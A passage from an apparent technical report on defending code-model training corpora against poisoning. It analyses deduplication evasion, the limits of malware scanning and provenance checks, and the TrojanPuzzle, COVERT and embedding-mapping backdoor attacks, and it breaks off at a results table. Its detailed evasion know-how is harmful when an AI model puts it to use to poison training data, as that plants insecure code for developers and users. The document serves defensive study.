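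Computing *J* for every pair is impractical, since a corpus of 654 million files has about 2 × 10¹⁷ pairs. MinHash replaces each file's set of 5-grams with a short list of numbers. To produce each number in the list, a hash function assigns every 5-gram a value that is effectively random but the same wherever that 5-gram occurs, and the program keeps only the smallest value in the file.

Two files have the same smallest number with probability *J*. Every 5-gram in the union is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two files' minimums match exactly when that 5-gram is in both files. The chance of this is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union, which is *J*.

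One comparison gives only a yes or a no, so the pipeline repeats the procedure with 256 hash functions. The share of the 256 minimums that agree estimates *J*, with a standard error of about 0.03 near the threshold.

The program still needs a way to find similar files without comparing every pair of lists. Locality-sensitive hashing does this by cutting each list into *b* bands of *r* numbers and sorting files into buckets by the contents of each band. Two files become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on one whole band with probability *J*ʳ, and fail to agree on any of the *b* bands with probability (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ. The probability that the program pairs them is therefore

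1 − (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ

As *J* rises, this probability stays close to zero at first, then climbs steeply and levels off near one. *b* and *r* determine where the steep part lies. With 25 bands of 10 numbers, the probability passes 50% at a similarity of about 0.7.

The program then links all candidate pairs into groups. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have little in common. The pipeline keeps one file from each group. BigCode at first checked the actual similarity of each pair, but Mou reports that skipping the check gave better models and saved time. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes an IBM pipeline that kept the check.

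### How many changes an attacker needs

Changing seven tokens in a 200-token file with 196 distinct 5-grams can bring *J* just under the threshold, if the seven are well apart from each other and from the ends of the file. Each of these tokens belongs to five 5-grams, so each change replaces five 5-grams with new ones. The two versions share 196 − 35 = 161 5-grams, and their union has 196 + 35 = 231, so *J* = 161/231 ≈ 0.697.

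If an attacker makes *k* separate changes to a file with *N* distinct 5-grams, the Jaccard similarity between the original and the changed version is *J* = (*N* − 5*k*)/(*N* + 5*k*). This falls below 0.7 once the attacker changes about 3.5% of the tokens. The next table shows how likely the program is to pair the two versions when it uses 25 bands of 10 numbers.

| Tokens changed, out of 200 | Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
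|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.858 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.774 | 86% |
| 7 | 0.697 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.593 | 13% |
| 15 | 0.446 | 0.8% |

An attacker who makes seven changes has only an even chance of success in a pipeline that doesn't check candidate pairs, but fifteen changes nearly always work. Making fifteen still takes very little effort, because renaming a variable that occurs fifteen times is enough and doesn't change how the program works.

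An attacker who wants many versions of one planted file has to make them differ from each other. This takes fewer changes per file, because if one version changes five places and another changes five different places, the two differ in ten. Grouping makes this somewhat harder. A chance match between any two versions merges their whole groups, so a large family would lose more files than the table suggests. The attacker can respond by making more changes or by having a language model write each file from scratch around the same payload.

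Ordinary editing usually doesn't change a file enough to escape deduplication. Chopra ran a similar deduplicator over every version of every source file from ten mature projects. The median file had 44 versions, of which two survived deduplication at the 0.7 threshold. The method is therefore good at removing copies that nobody deliberately disguised.

Deduplication also compares only whole files. Chopra examined a random sample of 306 repositories after deduplication and found that, in the median repository, 4.5% of the source code still lay inside passages of at least 128 bytes that also appeared in other files of the same repository. A payload can be much shorter than that, so an attacker can put the same insecure line into thousands of otherwise unrelated files. Removing every repeated line would destroy the corpus, because honest programmers also often write the same short lines.

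*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similar result for comments planted on otherwise ordinary web pages. A document-level deduplication filter made no difference to how many of the comments survived, presumably because the pages differed enough that the planted text alone did not make them duplicates.

Deduplication reduces 250 uploads of the same file to a single copy, which BigCode's model sees four or five times in training because BigCode made that many passes over the data. But an attacker who uploads 250 files that are different enough gets nearly all of them into the corpus. Deduplication still raises the minimum skill an attacker needs, because copying one file no longer works.

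### Which copy survives

When an attacker alters a copy of someone else's file, deduplication can help or do harm, depending on whether it discards the altered version or the original. Suppose the attacker clones a project and changes one token, the name of an encryption mode. In a 200-token file, the similarity between the two versions is 0.95, so the pipeline will almost certainly group them and discard one.

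Lozhkov and colleagues preferred files from repositories with more stars and forks, and used the latest commit date to break ties. They did this to keep files from the same repository together. Chopra examined the program that produced The Stack v2 and found an optional ranking by licence, then stars, forks and latest revision date.

These rules could favour the altered clone. If the original project has three stars, the attacker can buy more for a few dollars. If neither repository has stars or forks, the attacker doesn't have to buy any, because the later commit breaks the tie and the clone has it. Many public files come from repositories with no stars, so such ties are probably common. The operators of the June 2026 malware campaign kept republishing their last commit to make their clones look recently updated, which would also have helped them win this tie-break.

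When deduplication keeps the clone, it leaves the poisoned version in the corpus and removes the correct one, which would have taught the model the opposite. This is an inference from the published rules, and neither BigCode nor Chopra tested it. It would not work against well-known projects, whose star counts are too hard to beat. The attacker would also have to alter many different originals, because each group of duplicates yields only one poisoned file. That seems feasible, given that the same campaign copied about 10,000 repositories.

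Other ways of choosing which file to keep also have problems. BigCode released a simpler script for a single computer, which Chopra reports keeps whichever file it reads first. Hugging Face's data-processing library datatrove keeps an arbitrary member of the group. Buying stars would not help an attacker there, but publishing more clones would. If ten slightly different poisoned copies share a group with one original and the choice is random, a poisoned copy survives ten times out of eleven.

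*The Stack v3* has a better rule against the attack when the attacker spends no money. Hugging Face ranks by stars, forks, permissive licence and then earliest repository creation, so the older repository ranks higher if stars, forks and the kind of licence are the same. GitHub records the creation date itself, which makes it harder to fake than a commit date, because Git lets committers set the date. But stars still come first, so an attacker who buys some can outrank a little-known original.

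Putting the creation date first would largely close this gap, but a developer would sometimes keep an abandoned original instead of the maintained copy that replaced it. Chopra recommends the opposite order, newest first, for corpora that include many versions of the same file. In the random sample, newest-first order kept the current version of 94% of files, up from 52%. Chopra expects that ordinary snapshots would benefit too, but did not measure this. For protection against poisoning, newest-first order is reasonable within one repository but risky between repositories, because a clone is always newer than its original. A developer could keep the newest version within each repository and the oldest repository within each group of copies.

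### What the malware scan looked for

BigCode also ran ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, over the source code, pull requests, notebooks and issues. It added signatures from Sanesecurity, a group that publishes extra detection rules, and left out those with a high risk of false alarms. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

A signature describes known malware. It may be the hash of a whole file or a byte pattern shared by a family of malicious programs. The scanner checks each file for these signatures and doesn't analyze what the code does.

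Most detections were of the kind of malware that criminals send to ordinary computer users. One signature for malicious VBScript, a Windows scripting language, accounted for 11,876 of them. Two of the ten most frequent signatures were labelled as spam. Text, HTML, JavaScript and VBScript files made up 72% of the files removed, and some of the text files may only have contained quoted malicious code. Python was not among the ten languages with the most detections. The tenth had 547, so the scan flagged at most 547 Python files in a corpus that had about 57 million of them after deduplication.

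This low number is weak evidence that the rest of the corpus was clean, because a signature can't detect the payloads that poisoners want. For example, the ECB mode from Schuster and colleagues' experiment is a documented option in ordinary encryption libraries, and it also appears in textbooks, tests and programs that have to read old data. A signature for it would flag all of these without distinguishing the planted files.

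The scanner is even less able to detect subtly wrong code. A loop that stops one item early contains no suspicious bytes, and whether it is wrong depends on what the function is supposed to do, which the scanner has no information about.

A shell command that downloads and runs a script, like the payload in Hu and colleagues' backdoor, looks more like malware, but many legitimate projects include commands of this form in their installation instructions. A scanner could recognise the attacker's address if it were already on a blocklist, but an attacker can register a new one.

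In the trojan campaigns on GitHub, the README files that linked to the malware were ordinary Markdown, and the StarCoder2 training set contained 81 million Markdown files. The pipeline could therefore discard the archives that held the malware but keep the text that directs people to them.

Scanning is more useful after someone has discovered a poisoning campaign. Developers can then write a signature for the planted code and run it over every corpus they hold. Lozhkov and colleagues used a similar method to remove files that contained the answers to certain programming tests, searching for the text with all spaces stripped out. The same search would find known poison with little compute, as long as the attacker had not varied it.

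### Removing code after release

BigCode also let developers ask for their code to be removed before training began. By the November 2023 deadline, 91 users and organisations had asked, and the team removed 1,561 repositories and 22,066 source files. This opt-out process doesn't protect against an attacker, who wants the code to stay in. It could also fail to help a developer whose repository was cloned and altered, since the clone would stay in the corpus after the original was removed.

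BigCode planned to update the first version of The Stack every three months and remove files that users had flagged as malicious since the last release, according to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice. According to the dataset's documentation, version 1.2 left out an initial set of flagged malicious files, which BigCode described as not exhaustive. That version covered opt-out requests up to February 2023. The next release listed, version 1.3, came more than three years later.

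Version 1.3 also dropped the repositories of users and organisations that were no longer on GitHub. This is similar to the delayed check that would catch many repositories with bought stars, and it would work fairly well against campaigns that use a new account for almost every repository. BigCode doesn't present the removal as a security measure. The removal can't help with models already trained on an older release, or with copies that other developers have already downloaded.

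### What newer corpora do differently

For *The Stack v3*, Hugging Face kept most of the v2 method and lists three main changes: a direct crawl of GitHub, file contents included in the dataset, and a revised near-duplicate step. That step now compares files across all programming languages instead of only within each one, and it now checks each candidate pair's estimated similarity before accepting the match.

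The check protects legitimate files that v2 would have discarded by mistake, but it also protects attackers' files. In the example above, a file with ten changed tokens had a 13% chance of being paired with the original by accident. With the check, this chance falls to almost zero, because an estimate from 256 hash functions would rarely be off by as much as 0.1.

Near-duplicate removal cut The Stack v2 by about half, from 67.5 to 32.1 terabytes, but cut v3 by about an eighth, from 113.7 to 99.3 terabytes. The comparison is rough because the two corpora came from different crawls. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the v3 team found a bug that had made the v2 pipeline discard more files than intended, which probably explains part of the difference. Survival rates measured on v2 may therefore be too low for a corpus built with the v3 pipeline.

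The documentation for v3 lists no malware scan among its processing steps. That is worse than v2 for catching known malware, but it makes little difference for the payloads discussed here.

The full version of the corpus now keeps every near-duplicate and records its group, along with its repository's stars and creation date, which could help defenders. A researcher could list the groups in which deduplication chose a newer repository's file over an older one's because the newer repository had more stars, then compare the two files for changes to security settings. This would directly test the tie-break weakness on real data.

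*UltraData-Code*, by Tu and colleagues, keeps about half of each group of near-duplicates, so it limits copies much less than The Stack v2 does. If an attacker uploaded 1,000 copies of a file with a token or two changed in each, The Stack v2 would keep one and this pipeline could keep 500. Its cleaning stage rewrites secrets, personal information and encoded data, and rejects generated or compressed code, but no stage is meant to find planted code.

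Other recent additions also improve the data without addressing an adversary. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* drops repositories that contain cloud keys or other server secrets, and removes the answers to several programming tests. The *daVinci-LLM* developers removed duplicates between their own crawl and Nvidia's code dataset, so a planted file in both would count only once. BigCode's engineers had considered an adversary by 2023, when Mou warned that someone with bad intentions could upload disguised test answers and pollute everyone's training data. Mou's article also called for further filtering of vulnerable code after deduplication.

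Some newer datasets include each repository's history rather than only a snapshot, which removes the one protection that the first step of the v2 pipeline offered. A snapshot taken after a maintainer reverses a malicious commit no longer contains the malicious code, but a history keeps it as an earlier version. If nobody notices the code, every later version of the file contains it too. Chopra measured this repetition for legitimate bug fixes in 12 well-known Python projects and found that a fix reappeared in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. A planted line that survived as long would appear about as often.

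Running near-duplicate removal across all versions would reduce those copies to one or two per file, but Chopra knows of no history dataset whose developers do this. In datasets that teach a model how programmers edit code, it would remove the small differences between versions that the model is supposed to learn. To remove a known malicious commit from such a dataset, a developer has to search every version on every branch.

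## What hashes, archives and signatures prove about a file's origin

Deduplication and malware scanning examine a file's contents. A developer can also check its origin. The tools in the table below can help establish whether the file has changed since the developer chose it or who published it, which are separate checks, but none of them can show whether the author was honest.

| Record | Has the file changed? | Who published it? | Is it honest? |
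|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the contents | Yes or no, if someone recorded the hash earlier | No answer | No answer |
| Author name and date in Git | No answer | Whatever the committer typed | No answer |
| Signed commit | Yes or no, since the signature | The holder of a particular key | No answer |
| Build attestation | Yes or no, since the build | A particular project and build process | No answer |

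### Files that change after someone has chosen them

The image datasets LAION-400M and COYO-700M are lists of captions and links, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of these websites' domain names had expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can serve a different picture to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. They call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address.

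Controlling 0.01% of either dataset cost at most $60 a year at 2023 prices. The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets, served no pictures and logged the requests. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

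Carlini and colleagues' other attack, front-running, works on datasets that copy a changing source at predictable times. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot twice a month and copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can estimate when Wikipedia will copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, ignoring bans and limits on editing. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

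Hashes prevent split-view poisoning. The curator records a SHA-256 hash of each picture, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted this check after the researchers contacted their curators. However, it also discards many pictures that websites have only resized or recompressed. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can craft pictures to fool it.

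The same remedy has much smaller drawbacks for source code, because an archive can keep the exact bytes of every version. The Stack v2 is also a list, and its users fetch the file contents from Software Heritage, whose identifiers are hashes. A list of GitHub addresses would be open to split-view poisoning, because a repository's owner can change its contents at any time.

A hash can't prevent front-running, because the content is already malicious when the curator records it. Carlini and colleagues propose copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors make corrections. On English Wikipedia, editors made about 50% of their reversals within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The closest equivalent for code is a hijacked repository, whose owner may notice within days. A developer could crawl repositories twice, a month apart, and drop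 any change the owner reversed in between.

### How one changed byte shows up

Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, names every file by a hash of its contents. To compute the hash, Git adds a short header with the file's length and applies the SHA-1 hash function, which produces 40 hexadecimal digits. For example, a project might have a README and a folder with two files, test.txt and notes.txt. The file test.txt contains "version 1" and a line break, and someone changes the 1 to a 2.

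| Object | What its identifier is computed from | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| test.txt | Its contents | 83baae61… becomes 1f7a7a47… |
| notes.txt and README | Their contents | Same as before |
| The folder | Names, permissions and identifiers of the files in it | Different |
| The project's top folder | The same, including the inner folder's identifier | Different |
| The commit | The top folder's identifier, the previous commit's identifier, author, date and message | Different |

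The two identifiers for test.txt look unrelated even though only one byte differs. The folder's identifier is computed from the file's, and the commit's from the folder's, so both change too. Each commit also includes the identifier of the one before it. A single 40-digit commit identifier therefore fixes every byte of the project and its history, and altering an old file changes every later commit identifier.

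*From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes how Software Heritage keeps all the code it has archived in one Merkle graph, a structure in which each identifier is a hash of the identifiers below it. The graph has five kinds of object: file contents, directories, revisions (commits), releases and snapshots of whole projects. A file that appears unchanged in a thousand forks has one identifier, so the archive needs only one copy of it.

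The archive's public identifier for an object is a SWHID (Software Heritage identifier). Version 1 SWHIDs use the same hashes as Git, so the SWHID for the first version of test.txt is "swh:1:cnt:" followed by its 40 digits. *Archiving and referencing source code with Software Heritage* (2020) explains that anyone can compute and check a SWHID without contacting the archive. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) describes optional additions to a SWHID that point to a place in the graph or to particular lines of a file.

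If a corpus builder publishes the SWHID of every file at release, outsiders can later confirm exactly which bytes were on the list, even if GitHub has deleted the repository. The builder can't swap a file afterwards without someone noticing. The list is useful for tracing a model's behaviour after an incident, but it doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on those files. If the pipeline changes a file during cleaning, for example by replacing an email address, the file no longer matches its SWHID, so the builder has to store the original SWHID next to the cleaned text.

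SHA-1 is also weak because researchers have been able, since 2017, to build two different files with the same hash. An attacker who wrote both files could in principle get the harmless one onto the list and deliver the malicious one, so a careful builder would record a SHA-256 hash as well.

A SWHID also doesn't record where a file was published. *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020) notes that the web addresses where the archive found the code are not strictly part of the graph. A file has the same SWHID in the original project and in an attacker's clone, so a builder has to rely on the archive's log of visits to learn where it appeared first. That log, like GitHub's record of when a repository was created, is harder to fake than a commit date, so a builder could use it to decide which near-duplicate to keep.

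### Who made a commit

Git records whatever name, email address and date the committer's computer supplies. GitHub matches the email address to an account and shows that account's owner as the author, without checking that the owner was involved. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) cites a 2021 attack in which malicious commits appeared in the source code of the PHP programming language under the names of legitimate developers. The impersonated person may never find out, because the commit doesn't show up in their GitHub activity.

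A signed commit is harder to forge than an unsigned one because the developer signs it with a private key, and GitHub checks the signature against the public key registered to the account. The signature also covers every file in that version of the project, so changing any of them would invalidate the signature. It doesn't show that the signer wrote or read those files, since someone who corrects a single spelling mistake still signs the whole project.

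Few developers sign commits with a personal key. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, examined 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Most of the signing involved platform keys. GitHub uses its own key to sign edits made through its website, and two platform keys accounted for 95.9% of the links between keys and authors. Of 62.6 million authors, 49.0% had no signed commits, 50.3% had only platform signatures and 0.74% had a personal key.

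The 0.74% is a generous estimate, because Mockus counted a key as personal even if it signed for as many as 50 author names. Personal keys were also hard to link to a person. In a random sample of 398, only 78 were on a public key server, and only 39 of those listed an email address that matched the commits.

Sharma and Kancherla studied 60 leading repositories over five years, excluding bots and edits made on GitHub's website. About 10% of the remaining commits had a valid signature. The share was 28.35% in security projects, 12.77% in web development, 5.95% in databases and 2.55% in machine learning. Signing increased in the year after GitHub introduced clearer labels for it in 2021, then declined.

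A model developer who required signatures would exclude more than four-fifths of commits, and an attacker could still pass the filter by editing files on GitHub's website or registering a key for a new account. Counting signatures across a project's history would be no better, because a cloned history keeps its original commits byte for byte, including their valid signatures. The trojan repositories of June 2026 contained copies of complete histories, and only the attacker's final commit would have lacked the real developer's signature.

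Signatures are more useful for detecting that someone else may have taken over a project. If a maintainer has signed every commit for three years and the newest one is unsigned, a crawler could take the last signed version instead. This would help against some hijackings, but only in the small minority of projects whose maintainers sign consistently.

### What build attestations add

A library package on a registry such as npm (JavaScript) or PyPI (Python) can differ from the repository it supposedly came from, because the maintainer builds it separately and uploads the result. A build attestation is a signed statement of how the package was built. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework defines what this statement should include, such as the source repository and the build service, and how well the build must be protected.

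Sigstore lets developers sign software without having to store signing keys for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes a process in which the build service proves its identity, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the package, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Anyone can then check that the package came from, for example, a particular GitHub project's release process.

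The share of packages with attestations depends on which packages researchers count. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found them on 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in four registries. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found them for 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages. That sample included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and part of it favoured frequent publishers, who often automate their releases. The lower figures are the better guide for anyone who wants to cover a whole registry.

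Rebuilding a package from its source and comparing the result with the published version provides an independent check. Solarin and colleagues automated this check on 34,005 packages, accepting harmless differences in documentation and metadata. For npm packages without attestations, the rebuild finished in 50.9% of cases and matched in 52.9% of those, so about 27% of the packages passed. About 65% of packages from Crates.io, the Rust registry, passed. The test excluded packages with no usable link to a repository, so the shares among all packages are lower.

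Most of the failures had harmless causes, such as a newer version of a build tool or files that the release process generated, so a developer who discarded every package that failed to match would lose a lot of legitimate code. Packages with attestations passed more often, but mainly because their maintainers had tidier release practices. The information recorded in the attestations raised the pass rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

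Attestations have a more basic limitation for training data because they describe packages, while the large code corpora described earlier collect files from repositories. An attestation could still help a developer identify the repository behind a popular package and choose it over a clone. However, an attacker can also produce a valid attestation for a package built from the attacker's own repository.

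### Malicious code from trusted publishers

XZ Utils is a compression tool that many Linux systems include. According to the timeline in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a contributor using the name Jia Tan had a first commit accepted in February 2022. After many plausible contributions, Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases, and on February 24, 2024, released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor (here, a secret way into computers, not a behaviour learned by a model). The backdoor targeted the program that administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. It was discovered on March 28, 33 days after the release.

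The release would have passed the usual provenance checks because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) treats the case as one in which the only trusted publisher signs malicious code with a genuine key. A hash would have confirmed that users received exactly what the maintainer had published.

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that Jia Tan put one malicious build file in the source archives uploaded by hand but not in the repository. Those archives came with signature files. Comparing the archives with the repository could have raised suspicion. The rest of the attack was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. A corpus built from the repository would have missed the build file and probably discarded the test files as non-code, while one built from release archives could have included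 the build file.

A poisoner can publish code from a new account immediately, without the two years of work that the xz attack took. The xz case still matters for training data because it shows that even a strict rule about who may publish doesn't guarantee that the code is safe.

An attack in May 2026 produced false assurance without a dishonest maintainer. TanStack is a family of popular JavaScript libraries. On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages within about six minutes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the GitHub security advisory. SLSA (2026), the project behind the framework, explains how they did it:

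1. The attackers proposed a change from their own fork. A badly configured workflow ran the fork's code with the trusted project's access.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that different workflows shared.
3. The real release workflow later loaded the cache. The attackers' code then read an identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages and sign their attestations.

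The attestations were valid and named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The malicious code came in through the cache during the build. A crawl of TanStack's main branch would probably not have collected it, but a corpus that included npm packages could have included it with valid attestations.

Several reports described the packages as having "Build Level 3" attestations, the strictest build level in the SLSA framework. The SLSA project disputes this. npm's built-in system reaches Level 2, which authenticates the build service but doesn't require it to isolate builds from one another. Level 3 requires that isolation, which would have blocked the poisoned cache. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but it concedes that no rule for checking the attestation afterwards could have protected users, because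 the attestation accurately described a compromised build.

An alert for packages published by failed runs could also have caught the attack early, because both release runs failed. Comparing the published package with a clean rebuild from separate machines might have exposed it too, since the two would have differed, at least where the build was reproducible.

Santos-Grueiro tested a more general rule on npm. This rule, an option in the package manager pnpm, refuses a release that has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Only 17.5% of the compromised packages had any such evidence before the attack, so the rule couldn't have flagged the rest. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence they had the access to produce.

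Waiting worked better in the same study, where refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases from documented attacks. A model developer can easily wait much longer than a day, but the delay, like a later check for deleted repositories, helps only if someone discovers the attack in the meantime.

### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with two other US agencies and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations record where their data came from in a signed, append-only ledger, and that whoever revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends that curators attach a hash to every item in a dataset and that users discard any item that doesn't match its hash. These measures deal well with data that changes after collection. The advice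 on web-scale datasets draws heavily on work by Carlini and colleagues.

The guidance also recommends formal certification from suppliers that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. Suppliers can realistically certify this because it covers only known compromises, but that also makes the certification weak, since a supplier could honestly certify a corpus with planted code that nobody had found.

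NSA admits that data crawled from the open web has no trusted curator and no original version to hash. It suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same picture on many websites. This would be a poor rule for code because it would favour attackers who clone files thousands of times, as in the malware campaigns on GitHub. It would also conflict with deduplication.

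The agencies advise organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it until some infrastructure for trust exists. Few code-model developers could follow that advice. The agencies also say it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering out malicious data, so developers have to work out the hardest part themselves.

A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that the standard formats show what a product contains but don't prove how it reached the user. The same would apply to a bill of materials for a dataset. If it listed each source and version, a developer could quickly identify which models had used a corpus later found to be poisoned, but the list wouldn't reveal the poisoning itself.

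### What an allow-list would lose

The strictest use of provenance is an allow-list, under which a developer trains only on code from publishers it trusts. This would stop the cheapest attacks, such as opening a new account and buying $10 worth of stars. An attacker would instead have to steal a trusted publisher's credentials or earn a place on the list.

No study has measured how much usable code such a list would keep, and the amount depends on the rule for inclusion. Requiring a personal signing key would leave about 465,000 of the 62.6 million authors in Mockus's data. They may write much more code than average, so the loss of code could be smaller than the loss of authors. But Sharma and Kancherla's figures suggest that the remaining code would over-represent security software and under-represent machine learning. Security projects may well set better examples of encryption, but a model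 also needs examples of other kinds of code.

Requiring repositories to have at least five stars made models worse in the experiments described earlier, and an allow-list based on signatures or attestations would admit far less code. It would also have accepted XZ Utils and TanStack. Some proposals try to reduce the risk of accepting compromised software by requiring more than one person's approval. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes collections of certified software components with verified origins. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* suggests that two of three independent parties should sign each release, which would have forced Jia Tan to deceive or compromise a second person. The paper argues this for xz but doesn't test it.

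An allow-list makes more sense for a small part of the data. A developer could restrict post-training examples, or code that handles encryption and passwords, to trusted publishers and keep the broad crawl for everything else. The training data would then include reliable examples of correct code that could offset insecure ones where they do the most harm. This would not help against a payload such as a download command, which an attacker can add to almost any kind of file.

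## TrojanPuzzle and later attacks built to pass static analysis

Provenance records can't show whether code is safe, so a developer who wants to keep insecure code out of a corpus has to examine the files, usually with a static analyser. Analysers do well against the attack Schuster and colleagues introduced, because it puts the insecure line in the training file as ordinary code. Since 2023, researchers have designed several attacks to evade these analysers.

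### The simple attack and the rule that catches it

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the earlier attack as a baseline, SIMPLE, in *TROJANPUZZLE*. The attacker copies public files and replaces a safe call in the copies with an insecure one. The surrounding code is the trigger.

The team targeted four faults from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses:

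- cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where a web page runs code that a visitor supplied;
- path traversal (CWE-22), where a visitor can reach files outside the intended folder;
- unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), where loading a data file can run commands;
- SQL injection (CWE-89), where text from a visitor changes a database query.

For cross-site scripting, the analyser Semgrep already had a rule against the insecure call. The rule found every poisoned file.

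To test the attacks, the team collected 614,901 Python files from 18,310 repositories and used some of them to fine-tune CodeGen, an open family of code models from Salesforce. In the main test, the fine-tuning set had 80,000 files, including 16 copies of each of ten poisoned files (160 in total, or 0.2%). For each fault, the researchers gave the model 40 unfinished files it had not seen and asked for suggestions. The table gives the share of these prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload, averaged over the four faults and three passes through the data. COVERT and TrojanPuzzle are the paper's two new attacks.

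| Model and fine-tuning set | Poisoned share | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 0.2% | 41.9% | 41.3% | 20.4% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 0.1% | 36.3% | 34.8% | 20.0% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 0.2% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 18.5% |

Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the path traversal payload for 12.5% of prompts and the SQL payload for 2.5%, and averaged just under 4% across the four faults. The attacks therefore raised the rate about five- to elevenfold. The poisoned models predicted ordinary code as well as clean models did.

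### COVERT and TrojanPuzzle

COVERT changes only where the payload is. A docstring is a block of quoted text that documents a Python function. Python doesn't run it, so analysers usually skip it, as they skip comments, but a language model trains on every token in the file. The attacker puts the whole poisoned file into a docstring, because if only the payload were there, the model would learn to suggest it in documentation and not in working code. As the table shows, COVERT did almost as well as SIMPLE.

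A defender can search the full text of each file, including docstrings, for the insecure call. This catches both SIMPLE and COVERT, but TrojanPuzzle is designed to evade it by never including the complete payload in the poisoned files.

Suppose the payload is three tokens, A B C, and programmers doing the targeted task usually have a line T C, such as an import statement, near the top of their file. The attacker makes many copies of a poisoned file. In each copy, a random word replaces C both after T and after A B. One copy has T *red* at the top and A B *red* further down, and another has T *lamp* and A B *lamp*. No copy contains A B C. The model learns to copy the word after T to the position after A B. When a programmer's file contains T C, the model writes A B C.

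This is harder to learn than a fixed payload, and TrojanPuzzle had about half the success rate of SIMPLE and COVERT with ten suggestions per prompt. The gap narrowed with 50 suggestions, when 38.5% of prompts produced the payload at least once, compared with 56.9% for SIMPLE and 54.6% for COVERT.

The attack also depends on the victim's file containing the missing token. Aghakhani and colleagues found a suitable line in 98% of the relevant files for cross-site scripting, 92% for deserialization and 88% for path traversal. For SQL injection, the missing token was a pair of quotation marks, which only 37% of the files had.

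All three attacks can also be detected after training. The model's suggestion contains the insecure call in plain code, so an analyser in the programmer's editor can catch what the training-data filter missed. Aghakhani and colleagues deliberately left this kind of check out of their discussion of defences, for a reason that matters for payloads that are not faults.

### Mapping one token to another

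TrojanPuzzle works only if the trigger and the payload share a token. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2025, first posted October 2024), Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger could find no common phrase that shared a token with the payload for four of the seven faults they studied. They therefore taught the model to translate the trigger's token instead of copying it.

The origin token, O, is the token in the trigger, and the bait token, C, is the token missing from the payload. The attacker chooses a mapping *M* with *M*(O) = C. In each poisoned file, a random token *k* replaces O in the trigger, and *M*(*k*) replaces C in the payload. The victim's file contains the trigger T O, and the model should apply the mapping and write the payload A B C. TrojanPuzzle is the special case in which *M* leaves every token unchanged.

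The mapping has to be one that a model can learn. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and Rubel and colleagues defined *M* as adding the same amount to each embedding:

*M*(*k*) = the token closest to φ(*k*) + *d*, where *d* = φ(C) − φ(O)

Here φ(*k*) is the embedding of *k*. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with O at (2, 1) and C at (5, 3), so *d* is (3, 2). A random token at (1, 4) would then map to the token nearest (4, 6). There is seldom a token at exactly that point, so in most training examples the shift differs slightly from *d*. The attacker also needs approximate embeddings. The team used those of the smallest CodeGen model for every attack, including attacks on larger models, to test whether the embeddings transfer.

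The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen models on about 3 gigabytes of Python from CodeParrot, a public dataset. Most tests used a poisoned share of 2%, ten times the share in the main TrojanPuzzle test. To reach that share, the researchers made 210 copies of each of 40 files, and they left about a seventh of the copies unaltered. The trigger was a one-line licence notice that appeared in 0.13% of the training files. The next table gives the share of all suggestions that contained the payload, first without the trigger and then with it.

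| Payload | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
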